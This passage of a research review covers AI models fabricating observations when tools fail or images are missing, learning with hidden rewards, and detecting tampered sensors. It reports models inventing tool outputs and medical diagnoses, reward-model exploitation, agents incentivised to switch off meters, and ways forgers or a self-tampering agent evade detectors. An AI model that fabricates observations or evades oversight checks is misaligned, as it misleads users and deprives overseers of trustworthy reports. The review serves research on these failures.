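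Other instructions helped less. When the prompt included an instruction to check the tool's output but no named alternative to answering, 6.5% of answers were still dishonest. Replacing the original instruction to rely on the tool with one to verify its output left 4.5% of answers dishonest. Sethi and colleagues conclude that a model needs a named state it can enter instead of answering. They also found that the standard prompts of nine popular agent frameworks contain no instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails.

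But the same model always reported server errors honestly without any such state. The line may therefore work mainly by making the model judge the tool's output before using it. The list of failures, which covers most of the types in the benchmark, may also help.

Adding the instruction to the prompts of three real frameworks cut dishonesty by roughly half to three-quarters, for example from 28.3% to 6.1% with CrewAI and from 12.1% to 5.8% with smolagents. A program can also read the line that the instruction asks the model to write. When the model declared a failure, the rest of its answer was honest more than 99% of the time, but when it left the line out, it fabricated in nearly half of cases.

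Every tool output in the benchmark was unusable, so a model that always declared a failure would have scored perfectly. Anyone who adopts the line should also test it on working tools to see how often the model rejects good data.

### Describing images that never arrived

Models that accept images can do the same when the entire image is missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images, such as what number appears on a license plate, without attaching the images. They call it a *mirage* when a model describes the absent image without expressing doubt. The models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did this more than 60% of the time on average.

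The answers were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas license plate number and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. The only evidence against these answers was the missing image, whereas patients who deny a paralysis have it in plain view.

Instructing the models to base their statements on the visual evidence made mirages more common, and most models then produced them in 90–100% of cases. Models acknowledged a missing image more often in the companies' chat interfaces than through the programming interface, but adding a line to the prompt that claimed there was one attachment removed most of that advantage.

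Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from five kinds of medical image, 200 times for each kind, again telling it that an image was attached when none was. The model diagnosed diseases, including heart attacks and skin cancers, more often than it reported normal findings. If a patient's photograph fails to upload, the patient could still receive a cancer diagnosis.

### Mirage as imputation

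Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain these answers as imputation, i.e. the model fills in the missing image from the question. Let $q$ be the question, $v$ the image and $a$ the answer. Someone who knows only the question can work out how likely each answer is by averaging over the images that might have come with it:

$$p(a \mid q) = \int p(a \mid q, v)\,p(v \mid q)\,dv$$

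This is just a rule of probability. Suppose now that the model does the same calculation, but weights each image by $\hat p(v \mid q)$, which is how likely its training data makes that image for that question. With ⊥ for the missing image, its answers then follow

$$p_\theta(a \mid q, \bot) = \int p_\theta(a \mid q, v)\,\hat p(v \mid q)\,dv$$

Suppose a user asks what is wrong in a chest X-ray that failed to upload. In the training data, 70% of the X-rays that come with this question show pneumonia, because people tend to publish the interesting ones. At the user's clinic the figure is 10%. When the model does see an X-ray, it reports pneumonia for 90% of those that show it and 5% of those that don't. Without an image, it will report pneumonia with probability

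$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.05 = 0.645$$

With the clinic's own rates, the result would be 0.135.

An agent should average in this way when a reading goes missing for a reason unrelated to its value. But the model takes its weights from the training data instead of the clinic, and it picks a single answer and presents it as an observation. The user reads "pneumonia", when an honest report would say that there was no image and that pneumonia is common in such pictures.

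Ahmed and colleagues simplify further by replacing the average with the answer for the most likely image. This works only when one kind of image dominates. In the example, it would give 0.9 instead of 0.645.

The account fits the skew towards disease and the variety of diagnoses across repeated runs. However, it was proposed after the skew was known, and it assumes the averaging without demonstrating it inside a model. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) suggests that two different processes may be at work. A model might form a false internal picture and answer from that, or it might answer from patterns in the text without any picture. The paper detects mirage-like answers from the internal activity of two open models, most clearly on radiology questions that gave few clues in the text, but leaves it to future work to show that the two processes are separate. The formula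 is compatible with either process, since it describes the answers and not how the model arrives at them.

### Why ordinary training doesn't penalise it

A model learns to answer questions about images by lowering its average loss on the training examples:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = E\left[-\log p_\theta(A \mid Q, V)\right]$$

Every example in this average has a question $Q$, the right answer $A$ and the right image $V$, so $p_\theta(a \mid q, \bot)$ doesn't appear in it. Two models that agree whenever an image is present will have the same loss, even if one reports that an image is missing and the other describes a made-up tumour. The model's behaviour without an image is therefore a side effect of what it learned with images.

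Training may also do little to discourage a model from ignoring the images it does get. The lowest possible loss for a model that uses the image is the entropy $H(A \mid Q, V)$, the uncertainty about the answer that remains once question and image are known. For a model that ignores the image, it is $H(A \mid Q)$. The cost of ignoring the image is the difference,

$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

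which is the information that the image adds to the question. If the image always settles a yes-or-no question and both answers are equally common, that cost is 1 bit. If the answer is "yes" 90% of the time it falls to 0.47 bits, and at 99% to 0.08.

Many benchmark questions are predictable in this way. Asadi and colleagues found that leading models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on six benchmarks when the images were removed. They also trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions without the X-rays, and it beat the leading image models and radiologists on new questions. But predictability varies a lot. Across the ten subject areas Ahmed and colleagues used, seeing the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points. Learning to read images, even perfectly, would not teach a model what to do when an image is missing.

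### Training models to decline

If models fail because their training never includes missing images, the obvious remedy is to include them. Ahmed and colleagues showed a model each training question four times: with the right image, with a blank one, with a wrong image from the same field (such as another chest X-ray) and with a wrong image from a different field. They trained it to give the usual answer in the first case and to refuse in the others. Before this, they trained the model to match questions with their images. In the one model where they used their main judge to measure the effect of that earlier stage alone, it made mirages more common.

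The full method reduced mirages in all 15 training runs, which covered ten models. The original models answered 45–88% of the questions with invalid images as though the image were valid, and the trained ones 3–18%. Four runs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave these averages:

| Image shown | Mirages before | Mirages after |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 74% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image, different field | 24% | 4% |
| Wrong image, same field | 38% | 24% |

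A wrong image from the same field is the hardest to catch, because the model has to compare the image's details with the question. Mixing up two patients' scans in a hospital would produce this kind of error. All the true mirage rates are probably lower, since the automated judge labeled more answers as mirages than human reviewers did.

The drawback is that false abstention, where the model refuses to answer even though the image is fine, rose from 2.6% to 14.8% on average. It ranged from 3.5% to 25% across runs that differed only in their random starting point. In one run with another model, InternVL3-8B, mirages fell to 3% but the model refused 44% of valid questions.

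Whether that is worth it depends on how often requests have an invalid image. Suppose 200 of 10,000 requests do, split equally between the three kinds. At the average rates for Qwen, training would prevent about 71 mirages and cause about 1,200 additional refusals, or 17 for each mirage prevented. If 2,000 requests had an invalid image, it would cause about 1.4 additional refusals for each mirage prevented. A developer can also adjust the balance between mirages and refusals after training. By making refusals slightly less likely, Ahmed and colleagues cut false abstention in one run from 29% to 10%, with a mirage rate of 10%.

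They then retrained the model on different sets of examples to see which ones mattered.

| Training examples | Mirages, blank | Mirages, same field | Mirages, different field | Valid questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72% | 37% | 25% | 2% |
| Valid images only | 100% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| Valid and blank images | 0% | 92% | 92% | 0% |
| All four kinds | 0% | 17% | 1% | 22% |
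| Valid images, some with unanswerable questions | 91% | 72% | 69% | 0.4% |

More training on ordinary examples more than doubled the overall mirage rate. Training on blank images taught the model to refuse only when the image was blank. Training it to refuse unanswerable questions did not carry over to missing images either, so a model seems to need examples of the specific kind of missing input it will encounter.

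A separate detector can do part of this job without retraining, but it can only discard answers, while training can also improve them. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that compares the question with the image before the model's answer is released. It let through about one in ten invalid inputs. Ahmed's group found that the best detectors prevented about as many mirages on Qwen2.5-VL-7B as training did, but left fewer correct answers on valid images (38–40%, compared with 45% after training and 55% originally).

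### Which models have researchers tested?

Most of these results come from models that were no longer the newest when the studies appeared.

| Study | Models tested | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Kaynar and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4 | 2024–2026 |
| Sethi and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash; fewer tests on Flash-Lite and two gpt-oss models | 2025 |
| Asadi and colleagues | GPT-5 to 5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | 2025 |
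| Ahmed and colleagues | Ten open models, including Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL3.5 | 2024–2025 |
| Miah and colleagues | 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K3 | 2023–2026 |

The last study, by Miah and colleagues, shows that the problem continued after the models of 2025. They report that mirages made up between 57% and 75% of all responses. Three-quarters of the inputs had a blank or unrelated image, so a model with a 75% rate never declined when it should have. Even the model with the lowest rate answered about 76% of the questions it should have declined. The stronger models did better when the prompt asked them to classify the image first.

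Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on "input hallucinations". *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of that card, says these include claiming to have tools that nobody provided and inventing the content of missing inputs. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 scored 89.5% on requests for unavailable tools and 91.8% on prompts that refer to missing context, while Mythos Preview scored 84.8% and 93.8%. Both models failed on roughly one prompt in ten, but these figures aren't comparable with the mirage rates because the prompts were different.

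None of the studies in the table tested the models of September 2026, which include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the two models in Anthropic's system card from that month, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. OpenAI says that Astra fills routine gaps from context and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome. That policy is sensible for incomplete instructions, but OpenAI's description doesn't show how often the model notices that a tool has failed. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6, but this claim covers factual mistakes as well as missing inputs. The older models' percentages should therefore not be taken as estimates for these newer ones.

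### Missing training, bad incentives or an unnoticed fault?

A model might invent an observation because its training never covered missing feedback, because its graders rewarded guessing, or because it did not detect that anything was wrong. These causes can occur together, but they need different remedies.

The evidence for the first explanation is strongest for missing images. Training on blank images removed mirages on blank images but not the others, which is hard to explain unless the lack of such examples in the original training was a large part of the problem. It can't be the whole explanation, since the original models sometimes declined to answer without this training.

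OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) makes the case for the second. If a test awards one point for a right answer and none for anything else, a guess with any chance of being right beats "I don't know". OpenAI compares two of its models on a test of factual questions:

| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |

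By accuracy alone, o4-mini wins. If each wrong answer cost a point, it would score −51 per hundred questions and the other model −4. With a penalty of $c$ points, a guess that is right with probability $p$ is worth making only if

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

so a penalty of three points makes it sensible to decline below 75% confidence.

This explains why a model might guess when it knows it lacks information, but it explains mirages less well. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. A model that was already guessing deliberately should have done about as well as before. None of the tool or image studies changed how a model's original training was graded, so none of them tested this cause directly.

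The best explanation for the results with partial data is that the agents didn't notice the fault. Telling agents to be honest helped those that had received an error message but not those that had received a truncated table. Having agents reason in writing, which gives them a chance to spot the problem, reduced fabrication for every type of fault.

An experimenter can test whether a model fabricates because it missed the failure, rather than for some other reason, by flagging the failure and changing nothing else. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped being dishonest when the status read "error", and DeepSeek-V4 stopped fabricating when the tool returned a message that the data was unavailable, so both had mostly failed to notice the fault. Llama 3.1 8B still fabricated in a third of runs after an explicit denial. A clearer error signal would do little for that model, which needs different training or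 incentives.

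## How should an agent learn when it cannot see its reward?

An agent that cannot see its reward should predict it from rewards it has seen in similar situations, and should sometimes give up some reward to observe more rewards. It should not treat a missing reward as zero. If a reward stays hidden whatever the agent does, the agent can assume the worst or extrapolate from cases it has seen, but either can go badly wrong.

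### Rewards that count unseen

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment generates a reward after every action and the agent always sees it. A *monitored Markov decision process*, or Mon-MDP, keeps the first assumption and drops the second. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, describe it as two linked systems. The environment has a state $s^e$, responds to an action $a^e$ and generates a reward $r^e$. The monitor has its own state $s^m$, such as whether a meter is on, and its own actions $a^m$, such as asking for a reading. It also has its own reward $r^m$, often a cost. The monitor decides what the agent sees:

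$$\hat r = r^e \quad \text{or} \quad \hat r = \bot$$

The agent tries to maximize

$$E\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \left(r^e_{t+1} + r^m_{t+1}\right)\right]$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count a little less. The sum contains $r^e$ and not $\hat r$, so a reward counts in full whether or not the agent sees it. Kazemipour and colleagues give the example of a human supervisor who hands out rewards and then leaves. The task hasn't changed, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. (A supervisor who stays and keeps the verdict secret is a different problem.)

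Hidden reward differs from hidden state, since a controller may know the position of every valve and still not know whether it has done well. Hidden reward also differs from the sparse reward of a board game, where most moves earn a reward of zero rather than an unknown one.

Research on Mon-MDPs usually assumes a *truthful* monitor, which shows either the real reward or ⊥ and never a false number.

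### Three treatments of ⊥

Suppose the controller on the water line can start its pump in two ways. A slow start with the spill meter on earns 4. A fast start with the meter off delivers more water and earns 6, but half the time it also causes a spill that costs 10. The controller sees the payment for the water, and gets ⊥ where the meter would have shown the penalty. The fast start is really worth

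$$6 - 0.5 \times 10 = 1$$

so the controller should start slowly. Whether it learns to do so depends on how it treats ⊥.

| Treatment of ⊥ | Estimated value of the fast start | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Read it as zero | 6 | Fast |
| Drop the step | 6 plus whatever the initial guess was | Depends on the guess |
| Predict the reward with a learned model | 1, once the model is accurate | Slow |

A controller that treats a missing reward (⊥) as zero will keep spilling water without ever detecting it. It would also have a reason to switch off any meter that might show a negative reward.

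If the controller drops the step instead, it never updates its estimate of what follows a fast start with the meter off, so that estimate stays where the programmer set it. With an initial value of zero, the fast start again looks worth 6. With an initial value of −10, it looks worth −4, and the controller makes the right choice by luck.

The third treatment uses a model $\hat R(s^e, a^e)$ that predicts the reward from the environment's state and action and ignores the monitor. When the controller sees a spill with the meter on, it therefore also learns the penalty for fast starts with the meter off. The agent trains this model only on rewards it has seen, not on the model's predictions.

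The model still needs enough data. After $n$ fast starts with the meter on, $k$ of which spilled, the controller estimates the value of a fast start as $6 - 10k/n$. It will wrongly prefer fast starts if fewer than a fifth of them spilled. The chance of this error is 50% after one such start, 3% after five and 1% after ten.

A truthful monitor can also mislead the model. Suppose spills often short out the meter, so that it reports only one spill in five but every clean start. Out of 100 monitored fast starts, the controller would see 10 of the 50 spills and all 50 clean starts. It would estimate the average penalty at 1.7 instead of 5 and the value of a fast start at 4.3, which is just high enough for it to choose the fast start wrongly. This is informative missingness again, and more data of the same kind would not correct it.

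*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) compares the three treatments on a simulated robot that waters eight plants in a ten-by-ten room. The robot earned 1 for watering a dry or partly dry plant, lost 1 for watering a wet one and lost 0.2 for watering the floor. It could give up 0.2 on any step to see its reward. The room has more than $10^{21}$ possible states, so the paper uses neural networks instead of tables.

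The robot with a reward model soon stopped asking to see its reward and came close to the best possible score. The robot that treated ⊥ as zero kept asking for monitoring. It counted watering a dry plant as worth nothing unless it saw the reward, so giving up 0.2 in reward to see a reward of 1 seemed worthwhile. In the pump example, treating ⊥ as zero discouraged monitoring because the hidden reward was a penalty. The robot that dropped steps with unseen rewards asked for monitoring whenever it watered a plant, because it had learned only from monitored steps.

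### Why optimism fails

A reward model helps only if the agent collects rewards to train it on. The usual way to get an agent to explore is optimism, which means giving every unfamiliar action a high estimated value. The agent then tries the action, and either the reward is as high as estimated or the agent lowers its estimate.

*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) gives an example in which this fails. An agent stands in a corridor with a small coin next to it on the left and a large coin at the far right end. It can see what a coin is worth only if it has first pushed a button, and pushing the button carries a penalty. The best plan is to take the large coin without pushing the button, but the agent has to push it at least once to learn that.

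Suppose the optimistic agent values both coins at 10, with a discount factor of 0.9. The left coin is then worth 10, and the right coin, four steps further away, is worth $10 \times 0.9^4 \approx 6.6$. Pushing the button first only lowers either value, so the agent takes the left coin and receives ⊥. Because ⊥ doesn't contradict its estimate of 10, the agent keeps taking the left coin indefinitely.

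Many algorithms express optimism as a bonus that shrinks with experience, such as $\beta/\sqrt{N}$. If $N$ counts the rewards the agent has seen, the bonus never shrinks for a reward it cannot see. If $N$ counts attempts, the bonus shrinks even though the agent has learned nothing about that reward.

Posterior sampling, in which the agent picks one plausible world at random and acts as though it were real, can fail for the same reason. The agent treats the coins' values in each sampled world as known, so it expects pushing the button only to lose reward. Extra visible rewards don't necessarily help either. Parisi and colleagues point out that if each empty cell carried a penalty proportional to its distance from the large coin, an optimistic agent would still take the small coin, because that ends the penalties sooner.

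### Exploring without reference to reward

Parisi and colleagues' solution is to take the decision about where to explore away from the reward estimates. At each step their agent finds the combination of state and action that it has tried least often, $(s^G, a^G)$, and computes

$$\beta_t = \frac{\log t}{N_t(s^G, a^G)}$$

If this exceeds a threshold, the agent tries to reach that combination. Otherwise it takes the action that currently looks best. With a threshold of 1, the agent will have tried every combination about 7 times after a thousand steps and about 14 times after a million. It never stops exploring, but the fraction of time it spends exploring falls towards zero. States include the monitor's state, so "take the right coin after pushing the button" is one of the combinations it tries.

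To travel efficiently, the agent learns a separate *successor function* for each goal, which predicts the discounted number of times it will reach that goal:

$$S(s_t, a_t) = E\left[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, \mathbb{1}\{s_k = s^G,\, a_k = a^G\}\right]$$

The agent learns this in much the same way as it would learn to maximize reward, but it replaces the reward with a score of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The monitor can't hide this score, because the agent always knows where it is and what it did.

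The researchers tested the method in small grid worlds with five kinds of monitor. One hid rewards at random, one penalized the agent for seeing them, one was controlled by a button, one had several experts, only one of them available at a time, and one required a correct sequence of penalized actions. Five rival exploration methods also used a reward model, but only the new method found the best policy in the vast majority of 100 runs for every world and monitor. Pure optimism was best when rewards were always visible and nothing was random, but it settled on inferior policies when half of the non-zero rewards were hidden.

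Outside a simulation, the method has the drawback that an agent that tries everything 14 times also causes 14 spills by a route it already knows to be bad. The method also needs a table of every state and action, so it doesn't carry over directly to a problem the size of the plant-watering room. Its guarantee holds only if the agent can see each reward under at least one condition.

### When the agent can never see a reward

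That last condition often fails. A sensor may not cover the whole plant, and the supervisor may never work evenings. If the agent can never see some reward, several versions of the world fit everything it could observe, and the best policy may differ between them. Researchers call such a Mon-MDP *unsolvable*.

Kazemipour and colleagues aim for the policy that does best in the worst of these worlds. Writing $[M]$ for the set of worlds that the agent can't tell apart from the real one,

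$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{M' \in [M]} V^\pi_{M'}$$

where $V^\pi_{M'}$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ would earn in world $M'$. In practice the agent gives each never-observable reward the lowest value that any reward can have. If it can see every reward, $[M]$ contains only the real world and the rule gives the ordinary best policy.

Suppose the spill meter can't work during a fast start, and the controller's only information about the penalty is that it lies between 0 and 10. The rule values a fast start at $6 - 10 = -4$, so the controller always starts slowly. If fast starts never spill, it loses 2 on every start and can't detect the loss. If the largest possible penalty were 1, the rule would value a fast start at 5, and the controller would choose it. The decision depends on a limit that someone has to supply in advance.

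There is also a practical difficulty. A pessimistic agent avoids any action whose reward it hasn't seen, so it may never discover that it *could* have seen the reward. An optimistic one will chase unobservable rewards forever. The algorithm, called Monitored MBIE-EB, deals with this by alternating between two kinds of episode:

1. In an *observe* episode, the agent ignores what rewards are worth and tries to see ones it has never seen.
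2. In an *optimize* episode, it assumes the worst about any reward it has still never seen and is mildly optimistic about the rest.

For the first kind, the agent needs to know when to give up. After $n$ attempts without seeing a reward, it calculates how likely the reward could still be to appear on the next attempt:

$$\mu_{\max} = 1 - e^{-\beta/n}$$

With $\beta = 3$, this upper limit is 95% after one failure, 26% after ten and 3% after a hundred. The agent therefore turns to other unseen rewards as failures accumulate. In the experiments, the number of observe episodes grew only logarithmically with the total number of episodes.

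Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the worst-case optimum on all but a limited number of steps. Leaving out logarithmic factors, that number is proportional to

$$\frac{|S|\,|A|\,H}{\varepsilon^3 (1-\gamma)^5 \rho}$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $H$ is the maximum length of an episode, and $\rho$ is the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward. A meter that works 5% of the time instead of always makes the bound 20 times larger. The paper shows in a simpler setting that no algorithm can essentially improve on this dependence on $\rho$.

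In one test, an agent had to reach a treasure chest in a grid where certain cells carried a hidden penalty of 10. The new algorithm learned to avoid those cells. The 2024 method did not, because it started with random guesses about them and never received feedback to correct those guesses. The new algorithm also succeeded when the monitor showed rewards only 5% of the time, though more slowly. It needed about 30% fewer steps when it started with information about how the monitor worked.

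The new algorithm beat the 2024 method on 43 of 48 benchmarks and matched it on the other five. This is good evidence that it learns faster, but weaker evidence for pessimism, because the benchmarks came from the 2024 paper, which focused mainly on rewards that an agent can see under some condition. In the treasure test, the hidden cells did carry the lowest possible reward, so the pessimistic guess happened to be correct.

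The algorithm also relies on counting visits, and the researchers tuned its settings by hand for each environment.

### Extrapolating from what the agent has seen

An agent that assumes the worst about every unseen reward ignores similarities between situations. In one of Mohammedalamen and Bowling's experiments, the watering robot could see its rewards only in the left half of the room. The task is formally unsolvable because the robot's observations cannot rule out that watering plants on the right is bad. A robot that assumed the worst about each action there would stay on the left and let half the plants dry out.

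The robot with a neural reward model watered the plants in both halves about equally well. Its model had learned that watering a dry plant earns 1, and applied this on the right too. Mohammedalamen and Bowling measured how well the model extrapolated as a ratio of its average squared errors:

$$\frac{E\left[(\hat R - r^e)^2 \mid \hat r = \bot\right]}{E\left[(\hat R - r^e)^2 \mid \hat r = r^e\right]}$$

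The ratio was 1.004, so the model was about as accurate where it had no feedback as where it did.

The next experiment had cacti in the right half only. Watering a cactus gave a reward of −1, which the robot never saw. It watered the cacti about as often as the plants, even though they looked different. The paper calls this *overgeneralization*. The ratio of the robot's error on hidden rewards to its error on visible ones rose above two billion. Predicting 1 when the truth is −1 gives a squared error of only 4, so the ratio could get that large only because the error on visible rewards was almost zero. Still, the result shows that nearly perfect predictions of visible rewards are no evidence of accuracy on hidden ones. The robot also can't calculate this ratio, because the numerator depends on rewards it never sees.

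The proposed remedy is to train many reward models from different random starting points and be cautious where they disagree. Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500. At each stage of learning, their method draws $N$ of the models and improves the policy using the average of the $k$ most pessimistic. Suppose six of ten models predict a reward of 1 for watering an unfamiliar plant, and four predict −1. The average is 0.2, so a robot that used all ten predictions equally would water the plant. Under a "5-of-10" rule, the robot uses the average of the worst five, which is −0.6, and leaves the plant alone. It still waters a familiar dry plant, because all ten models predict a positive reward for doing so.

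The test used a "botanical garden" in which the robot could see the rewards for plants and cacti on the left and met new kinds of plant on the right. The robot's input image coded ordinary plants as [1,1,0] and cacti as [0,1,1].

| What the robot watered | Ordinary reward model, times per episode | 5-of-10 rule | 1-of-10 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plants, left | 3.28 | 30% more | 29% more |
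| Ordinary plants, right | 4.13 | 17% more | 16% more |
| New plant [1,0,0] | 4.01 | 80% less | 81% less |
| New plant [1,1,1] | 0.10 | 44% less | 59% less |

The ordinary model watered the plant coded [1,0,0] about as often as real plants. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suggest that it treated this code, the exact opposite of a cactus's code, as a kind of super-plant. But the average varied a lot between runs, with a 95% interval from 0.81 to 8.02.

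This kind of caution depends on the models disagreeing. In the garden, the robot had seen that watering some things is bad, and the models could generalize from that in different ways. In the earlier cactus room, it had seen only plants and floor, so 500 models trained there might all predict that watering anything that grows is good. The garden experiment didn't test that case.

### Checking a few outcomes

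An agent with an unreliable prediction can also pay for the truth now and then. Wang (2026), in *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, studies agents that get a free but possibly biased estimate of their success and can buy a check of the real outcome afterwards. The agent corrects the estimate with a *doubly robust* formula. In its usual form, if the agent checks a random fraction $p$ of outcomes, it scores each one as

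$$\hat Y + \frac{V}{p}\,(Y - \hat Y)$$

where $\hat Y$ is the estimate, $Y$ the real outcome, and $V$ is 1 if the agent checked and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose the controller that estimates every fast start to be worth 6 checks 5% of them. It scores a start at 6 if the start is unchecked or if the check finds no spill. A checked start with a spill was worth −4, so its score is $6 + 20 \times (-10) = -194$. That happens once in 40 starts, so the average score is exactly 1. The average is correct however wrong the estimate is, but the scores are noisy, so the controller needs many starts to benefit.

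Wang tried this on a language model learning arithmetic from a reward model it could exploit. Training on the reward model alone lowered the language model's accuracy from 82% to 32%. Checking 5% of the answers raised accuracy to 98%, the same as checking all of them.

Checking the hidden events that lead to an outcome can be even more useful. Suppose the outcome depends jointly on three hidden events, and the agent has an early clue to each. If each clue has a correlation of 0.6 with its own event, the three clues combined have a correlation of only $0.6^3 \approx 0.22$ with the outcome, and any one clue alone has none. The number of checks needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the correlation, so learning from outcomes takes about eight times as many checks as learning from the events. In Wang's experiments with four events, it took 87 times as many.

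But the agent still needs to check some outcomes. Wang considers pairs of worlds that produce the same reports and the same hidden events, but with success and failure swapped. An agent that never checks an outcome can't guarantee better results than a coin toss in both worlds, however much other data it collects.

### Rewards that no experiment could reveal

If no check exists, even an agent that knows exactly what it values may be unable to learn how to get it. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the example of an agent that has two actions and always receives the same observation, ⊥. The agent knows that one hidden state is worth 1 and another is worth 0, but not which action leads to which state.

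| | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| World A | 1 | 0 |
| World B | 0 | 1 |

More experience will not help the agent. If the two worlds are equally likely, every policy earns an average of 1/2 per round, while an agent that knew which world it was in would earn 1 per round after the first. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a first reward of 1/2 for both, their discounted totals are 50 and 99.5.

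Replacing the hidden reward with its expected value, given what the agent has seen, leaves the agent's own expected total unchanged. But it makes the comparison with the informed agent misleading, because the informed agent would also score 1/2 per round and the calculated shortfall would drop from 49.5 to zero.

Kosoy attributes the problem to giving different rewards to states that no observation can distinguish. Kosoy proposes defining a state by the probability of each observation after every possible sequence of actions. Two hidden states with the same probabilities are then one *instrumental state* and must have the same reward. Kosoy also requires the reward of a mixture of states to be the average of their rewards, because the agent cannot distinguish a 50:50 mixture of two states from a coin toss between them.

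Kosoy proves that for every continuous reward function that satisfies these conditions, the agent could carry out some experiment to estimate its reward. The experiment always ends, and its result is correct on average for the state in which it began.

An experiment that reveals the reward may also reduce it. Kosoy imagines an agent that makes paperclips inside a closed box by pulling levers on the outside. It can open a shutter to look, but doing so disrupts the machinery and ruins the paperclips. The agent should look occasionally to learn which levers work, and otherwise keep the shutter closed and earn reward it cannot see. For a class of problems in which the agent sees the state but doesn't know how much reward it gives, Kosoy proves that the average shortfall against a fully informed agent approaches zero as the discount factor approaches 1. The bound on this shortfall is larger when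 the experiments take longer, and the proof assumes that every mistake is reversible.

Kosoy's approach and the worst-case rule differ most when a harm leaves no trace the agent could ever detect. Suppose fast starts might leak into a neighbour's well, and nothing the controller can ever observe depends on whether they do. A controller following the worst-case rule assumes they leak and starts slowly. Under Kosoy's definition, the leaking and non-leaking worlds are the same state with the same reward, so the controller has no reason to avoid fast starts. It can learn its objective, but only because the definition excludes the harm to the neighbour. The worst-case rule keeps that harm in the objective, but makes the controller give up fast starts even if they are harmless. It also cannot choose between the actions in Kosoy's two-action example, because it assigns both the same minimum.

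The engineers can avoid the choice by giving the controller something to observe, such as a test of the well water. The reward then satisfies Kosoy's condition, and the controller no longer has to assume the worst.

An agent can't always learn without seeing its reward. Kosoy points out that an agent observes nothing after its own destruction, so in this framework every world in which it has been destroyed is the same state. A bodyguard robot could not prefer a world where it was destroyed stopping a bullet and its client lived to one where it was destroyed and the client died. Kosoy suggests that such an agent might defer to an outside adviser about what happens after its destruction, but leaves the proof that it could learn this way to future work.

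## How can tampering with a sensor be detected?

An agent can detect a falsified reading when the reading conflicts with the agent's forward model, with its other sensors, or with a secret that the forger doesn't know. A forger who knows the system, sees the agent's commands and controls enough of the sensors can produce readings that pass all three checks. Detection is harder still when the agent itself does the tampering, because it knows its own commands. The people overseeing it then need to find out what its model represents about the tampering, and current methods for this work only in some test cases.

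### Adding up the prediction errors

Suppose first that an outsider falsifies the flow meter on the water line. The standard test asks whether the controller's recent prediction errors are larger than they should be. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues, in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, describe a version called the chi-squared detector. For a single sensor, it divides each squared prediction error $z_t^2$ by its expected value and adds up the last $N$ results:

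$$g = \sum_{t=k-N+1}^{k} \frac{z_t^2}{P^- + r}$$

$P^-$ is the variance of the prediction and $r$ is the variance of the sensor noise. If the model is right and no one has tampered with the meter, each term averages 1, so the sum over ten steps is about 10. The sum then exceeds 18.3 only 5% of the time, so 18.3 is a reasonable alarm threshold.

With a prediction variance of 4 and a noise variance of 1, the expected squared error is 5. A meter that shows zero when the controller predicts ten adds 20 to the sum in one step and sets off the alarm. But a forger who shifts every prediction error by one litre a minute raises the average sum only from 10 to 12 and increases the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 12%.

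The test can only compare readings with predictions, because it has no independent measurement of the water. A forger with a copy of the forward model can send the predicted reading plus the usual amount of noise, and will set off the alarm no more often than a meter that hasn't been tampered with. Mo and Sinopoli (2010), in *False data injection attacks in control systems*, analysed an attacker who corrupts some of the sensors and chooses false readings to destabilise the system without triggering the detector. Encrypting the meter's signal doesn't prevent false readings, because an attacker can interfere with the sensor physically. Weerakkody and colleagues give the example of heating a temperature sensor, which then encrypts and sends the misleading temperature as usual.

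*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) applies a related test to 19 open-weight language models. It replaces one word with another while a model is writing, then measures the change in the model's confidence and, separately, whether the model's text shows that it noticed. The two measures can differ, as they did in the prefilling experiments.

### Replaying old readings

In a replay attack, the attacker records the sensor's normal output for a while, then sends the recording in place of the live readings while interfering with the plant. The attacker doesn't need a model to forge the readings this way. CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar* compares this to intruders who play back old security video. The Stuxnet malware used a replay to hide its attack on centrifuges at uranium enrichment plants in Iran.

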